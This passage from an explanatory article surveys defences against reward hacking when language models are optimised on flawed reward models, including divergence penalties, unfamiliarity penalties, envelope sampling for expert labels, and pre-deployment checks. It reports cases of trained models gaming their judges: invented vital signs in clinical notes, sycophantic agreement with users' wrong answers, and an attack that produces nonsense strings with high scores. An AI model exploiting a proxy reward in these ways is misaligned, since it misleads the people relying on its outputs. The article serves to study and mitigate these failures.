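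Real reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token strings with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with one of them. Two of the three sets of scores looked approximately normal, and the third was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would move 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They didn't search every string, so rarer and higher scores may exist.

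They therefore doubt that heavy tails explain the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. They attribute the decline to dependence between error and quality, which an overvalued edge also produces.

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. The dial's scores never exceed 1, so no policy can gain much from a tiny amount of probability. But the bound doesn't fix the flat bonus, and it can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits really are heavy-tailed. If a designer clips the reward, the agent has no reason to care how large a huge gain or loss is.

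### Penalties on large changes in probability

Several defences replace the KL penalty with one that reacts more strongly to large ratios between new and old probabilities. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a companion post to the paper by Kwa and colleagues, points out that capping the ratio, much as a quantiliser does, still gives useful results with heavy-tailed errors. With a cap of ten, the probability of the outputs above 1,000 in the table could rise only from one in a billion to one in 100 million, which would add almost nothing to the average.

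In the table, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises as the outputs become rarer, while the KL divergence falls. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergences as the penalty. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the rise in proxy reward for a broad family of heavy tails that excludes power laws like the one in the table. Best-of-n has a similar limit because it can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of n.

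They tested the penalties by training a language model on a small reward model's scores. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to a power of up to ten, which exaggerates the extremes without changing the ranking. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

The researchers created the heavy tails themselves, and they say commonly used reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. The comparison also gave every penalty the same weight, but a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same policy, so part of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty.

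Limiting the rise in proxy reward also doesn't necessarily protect true reward. By Zhang, Li and colleagues' formula, the best policy for the dial with the flat bonus puts all its probability on the strips if the permitted divergence is at least log(1/0.0027), or 5.9 nats. A quantiliser with q = 0.0027 does the same.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. When the two are jointly normal, the goal keeps rising with the measure, even though the correlation between them falls to zero at the extreme. When the goal is exponentially distributed and the errors depend on it and have a heavy tail, the goal falls towards zero. Tail shape still matters in these examples, but the counterexample by Kwa and colleagues shows that a light tail doesn't guarantee safety once the errors depend on quality.

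*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a related penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, when selecting among sampled answers. In best-of-n, one number controls both how many answers the program draws and how strongly it selects among them. The new method separates the two, and the paper proves that drawing more answers doesn't worsen its performance. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, the method is too conservative in practice and struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen number of draws.

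Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a chi-squared penalty from a worst-case argument. They suppose that the true reward could be any function with correlation r to the proxy under a reference policy, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these. Let e be the policy's average proxy reward in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and let χ² be its chi-squared divergence from that policy. Its gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

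r·e − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − e²).

For the dial with the flat bonus and uniform draws, r is 0.51. Suppose a program weights each setting by how far its proxy reward exceeds the lowest value, 0.19. The second term is then zero, and the formula guarantees that true reward rises from 0.667 to 0.732. This is slightly higher than the most that best-of-n achieved with this proxy, which was at n = 2.

The guarantee requires a good estimate of r, and it covers only policies that stay where the reference policy sometimes goes. Elsewhere, the correlation places no constraint on the true reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

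### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The penalties described so far depend on how probable an output is, regardless of how the reward model processes it. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar to the reward model. This reverses curiosity, an exploration method that gives a learning agent a bonus for inputs it can't yet predict.

The method needs two networks:

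1. The target network is the first few layers of the reward model. For each answer, it produces a list of numbers that represents the answer inside the reward model. It doesn't change.
2. The predictor network is a smaller network that learns to produce the same numbers for ordinary answers, which the language model writes to a set of training questions. Nobody has to label these answers.

The predictor does well on answers like those it learned from and usually worse on others. Its squared error therefore serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The program samples n answers and returns the one with the highest value of

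R̂ − λ · (prediction error),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Even a small penalty can help. If it takes 0.01 off the score of only the settings in the dial's strips, any draw within 0.1 of the centre beats every edge setting. With the clipped normal base distribution, the chance that best-of-257 returns an edge setting then falls from a half to almost zero. If the bonus had raised the strips to 1.1, the penalty would have to exceed 0.1 to have this effect.

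The researchers tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and varied, difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K questions. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct with 512 draws.

| Problem set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
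|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the damage from many draws on GSM8K. Fewer draws would also have given part of the gain, since the reward model alone reached 79.3 per cent at its best number of draws. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model with the penalty did worse at 512 draws than the reward model alone did at its peak of 17.3 per cent. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best on both harder sets. This suggests that the reward model's scores were misleading there, and that a penalty can only partly make up for them.

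The strength of the penalty mattered but didn't need fine tuning. The researchers put both scores on the same scale and varied the penalty's share of the total weight. With 512 draws on GSM8K, accuracy was 76.0 per cent when that share was 0.4, 80.2 per cent at 0.6 and 81.0 per cent at 0.8. When they replaced the target with a random network, as in one standard version of curiosity, accuracy never rose above 74.9 per cent. A larger predictor matched the target more closely but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because it could also reproduce the features of unusual ones.

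In one example, a short, correct answer that followed the required format ranked 976th out of 1,000 on the reward model alone and first with the penalty. The wordy, wrong answer mentioned earlier, which ignored the format, fell from first to 996th. Some of the improvement may therefore come from enforcing the format, which a simple rule could check.

The method is less useful when a good answer is unusual. Suppose a routine solution is worth 0.8, an original one is worth 1, and the proxy scores both correctly. A penalty of 0.3 on the original solution lowers its score to 0.7, so the program returns the routine one. The reweighted rules in Bayesian optimisation involve the same trade-off. The method may also fail to penalise a wrong answer that looks familiar, such as one with a single wrong digit.

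Training a model against the penalised score would be a harder test than selecting among 512 answers. The predictor's error would become part of the proxy, and training could find odd answers that the predictor happens to reproduce well. This is a realistic worry because quality fell in the likelihood experiment when there was no upper bound.

### Labelling the outputs that training will favour

An engineer can correct the proxy's errors, rather than steer the optimiser away from them, by collecting more labels. Labelling ordinary outputs is inefficient, though. On the dial with the clipped normal base distribution, only one draw in 370 lands in a strip. If the engineer labels the winners of best-of-257 instead, half of the labelled outputs are in the strips.

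Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, developed a more systematic version. They start with a cheap judge, usually a language model, and a budget for a small number of expert labels. They use the labels to correct the judge before training a model against it, so they have to choose which outputs the expert should see.

Their answer is envelope sampling. They consider every reward within a chosen distance of the current judge, since any of these might be the true reward or the corrected judge. Each would lead to a different trained model. For each output, they take the highest probability that any of these models would give it, and then sample outputs for labelling in proportion to those maxima:

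ρ*(y) ∝ max over f of π_f(y),

where π_f is the model that ideal training would produce from reward f. An output that could become common after training therefore has a good chance of getting a label, even if the untrained model almost never produces it.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the corrected judge is at most

(β/2) · C · V.

Here V is the variance of the judge's remaining error over the sampled outputs. C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under one of the possible trained models to its probability of being selected for labelling. Envelope sampling minimises the worst-case value of C.

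There is no need to train all these models, because the required probabilities depend only on π_j, the model trained on the current judge. The program draws outputs from π_j and keeps each one with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs. This spreads the labels over many possible exploits instead of using them all on the most common one. Labelling samples from π_j directly worked less well when the judge overrated several bad outputs by different amounts.

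A simple example shows how many labels the method can save. There is one good output and K bad ones, which the judge overrates. The untrained model produces some bad output with probability ε, split evenly among them, and a label corrects only the output it belongs to. The number of labels needed grows as (K/ε) log K when outputs are sampled from the untrained model, and as K log K when they are sampled from the envelope. No sampling method can improve on K log K by more than a constant factor.

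With 100 bad outputs and ε = 1 per cent, labelling all of them takes an average of about 52,000 draws from the untrained model. By the theorem, about 1,540 envelope draws are enough, with 95 per cent confidence. A judge that generalises from its corrections would need far fewer in both cases.

In the first of two experiments, a language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. A judge scored the notes for completeness but overrated those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra provided the reference labels, and another model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions.

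| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The figures are averages over three runs. The original judge rated both trained models' notes as more complete, but only the model trained after envelope sampling improved without inventing more vital signs. Its reference quality was barely higher than the untrained model's, so the method mainly prevented harm. The reference was also a language model, and physicians might have judged the notes differently.

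In the second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers allowed only two answers to each question, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate the effect of training exactly. The untrained model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time. Optimising for the original judge raised this to 37.7 per cent.

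The error rate was 2.1 per cent with 256 envelope labels, but still above 33 per cent with 256 labels on the untrained model's answers. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the untrained model. Even when both methods had labelled 58 different answers, the error rate was 19.4 per cent with the envelope and 36.9 per cent with the untrained model's samples, because those labels had mostly confirmed correct answers.

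The method assumes that the true reward is reasonably close to the judge, and the researchers acknowledge that one usually can't verify this. It also needs a way to sample from a model optimised for the flawed judge, which may take an extra training run. After the correction, training may favour outputs nobody has labelled, so an engineer may have to repeat the process. The method also can't correct a mistake in the judge that the experts share.

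### Checks before deployment

An engineer can look for edge errors without knowing whether an optimiser would exploit them. The easiest check is to score extreme inputs. On the dial, testing −1, 0 and 1 takes three labels and reveals all three bonuses. For a reward model, the inputs could be an empty answer, a good answer with ten pages of padding, a page of headings, or a random string. None of these should score higher than a good answer.

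People don't always think of the right extremes, so it helps to search for them automatically. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe an attack that trains a model to produce whatever token sequences a reward model scores highly, even if they are nonsense. When they tested the attack with a KL penalty, the score from the targeted reward model kept rising, while the score from another reward model rose and then fell. Such an attack finds faults that might never appear in ordinary use, so an engineer still has to judge how likely the real optimiser is to find them.

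With many variables, no one can test every combination. Checking both limits of twenty variables, one variable at a time, takes 40 inputs, but checking every combination of those limits takes more than a million. The one-at-a-time check could miss a bonus that appears only when several variables are extreme together. Best-of-n would rarely find such a bonus either, though a gradient method might.

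The other check is to run the search and have someone label the highest scorers. Suppose an engineer draws 10,000 settings from the dial's clipped normal distribution. About 27 of them land in the flat strips and share the top score. If the engineer labels the top 20, all 20 will almost certainly be bad. A random sample of 20 settings would have only a 5 per cent chance of including any from the strips.

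The labels must come from a source independent of the proxy. Even then, if 20 top scorers are all labelled good, the true share of bad ones among top scorers could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The test search should be at least as extensive as the real one. A test with 64 draws would suit a product that uses best-of-16 but would be far too small for a training run that samples 59,000 programs. The test also has to use the same base distribution, as Gui and colleagues' results on Python programs showed.
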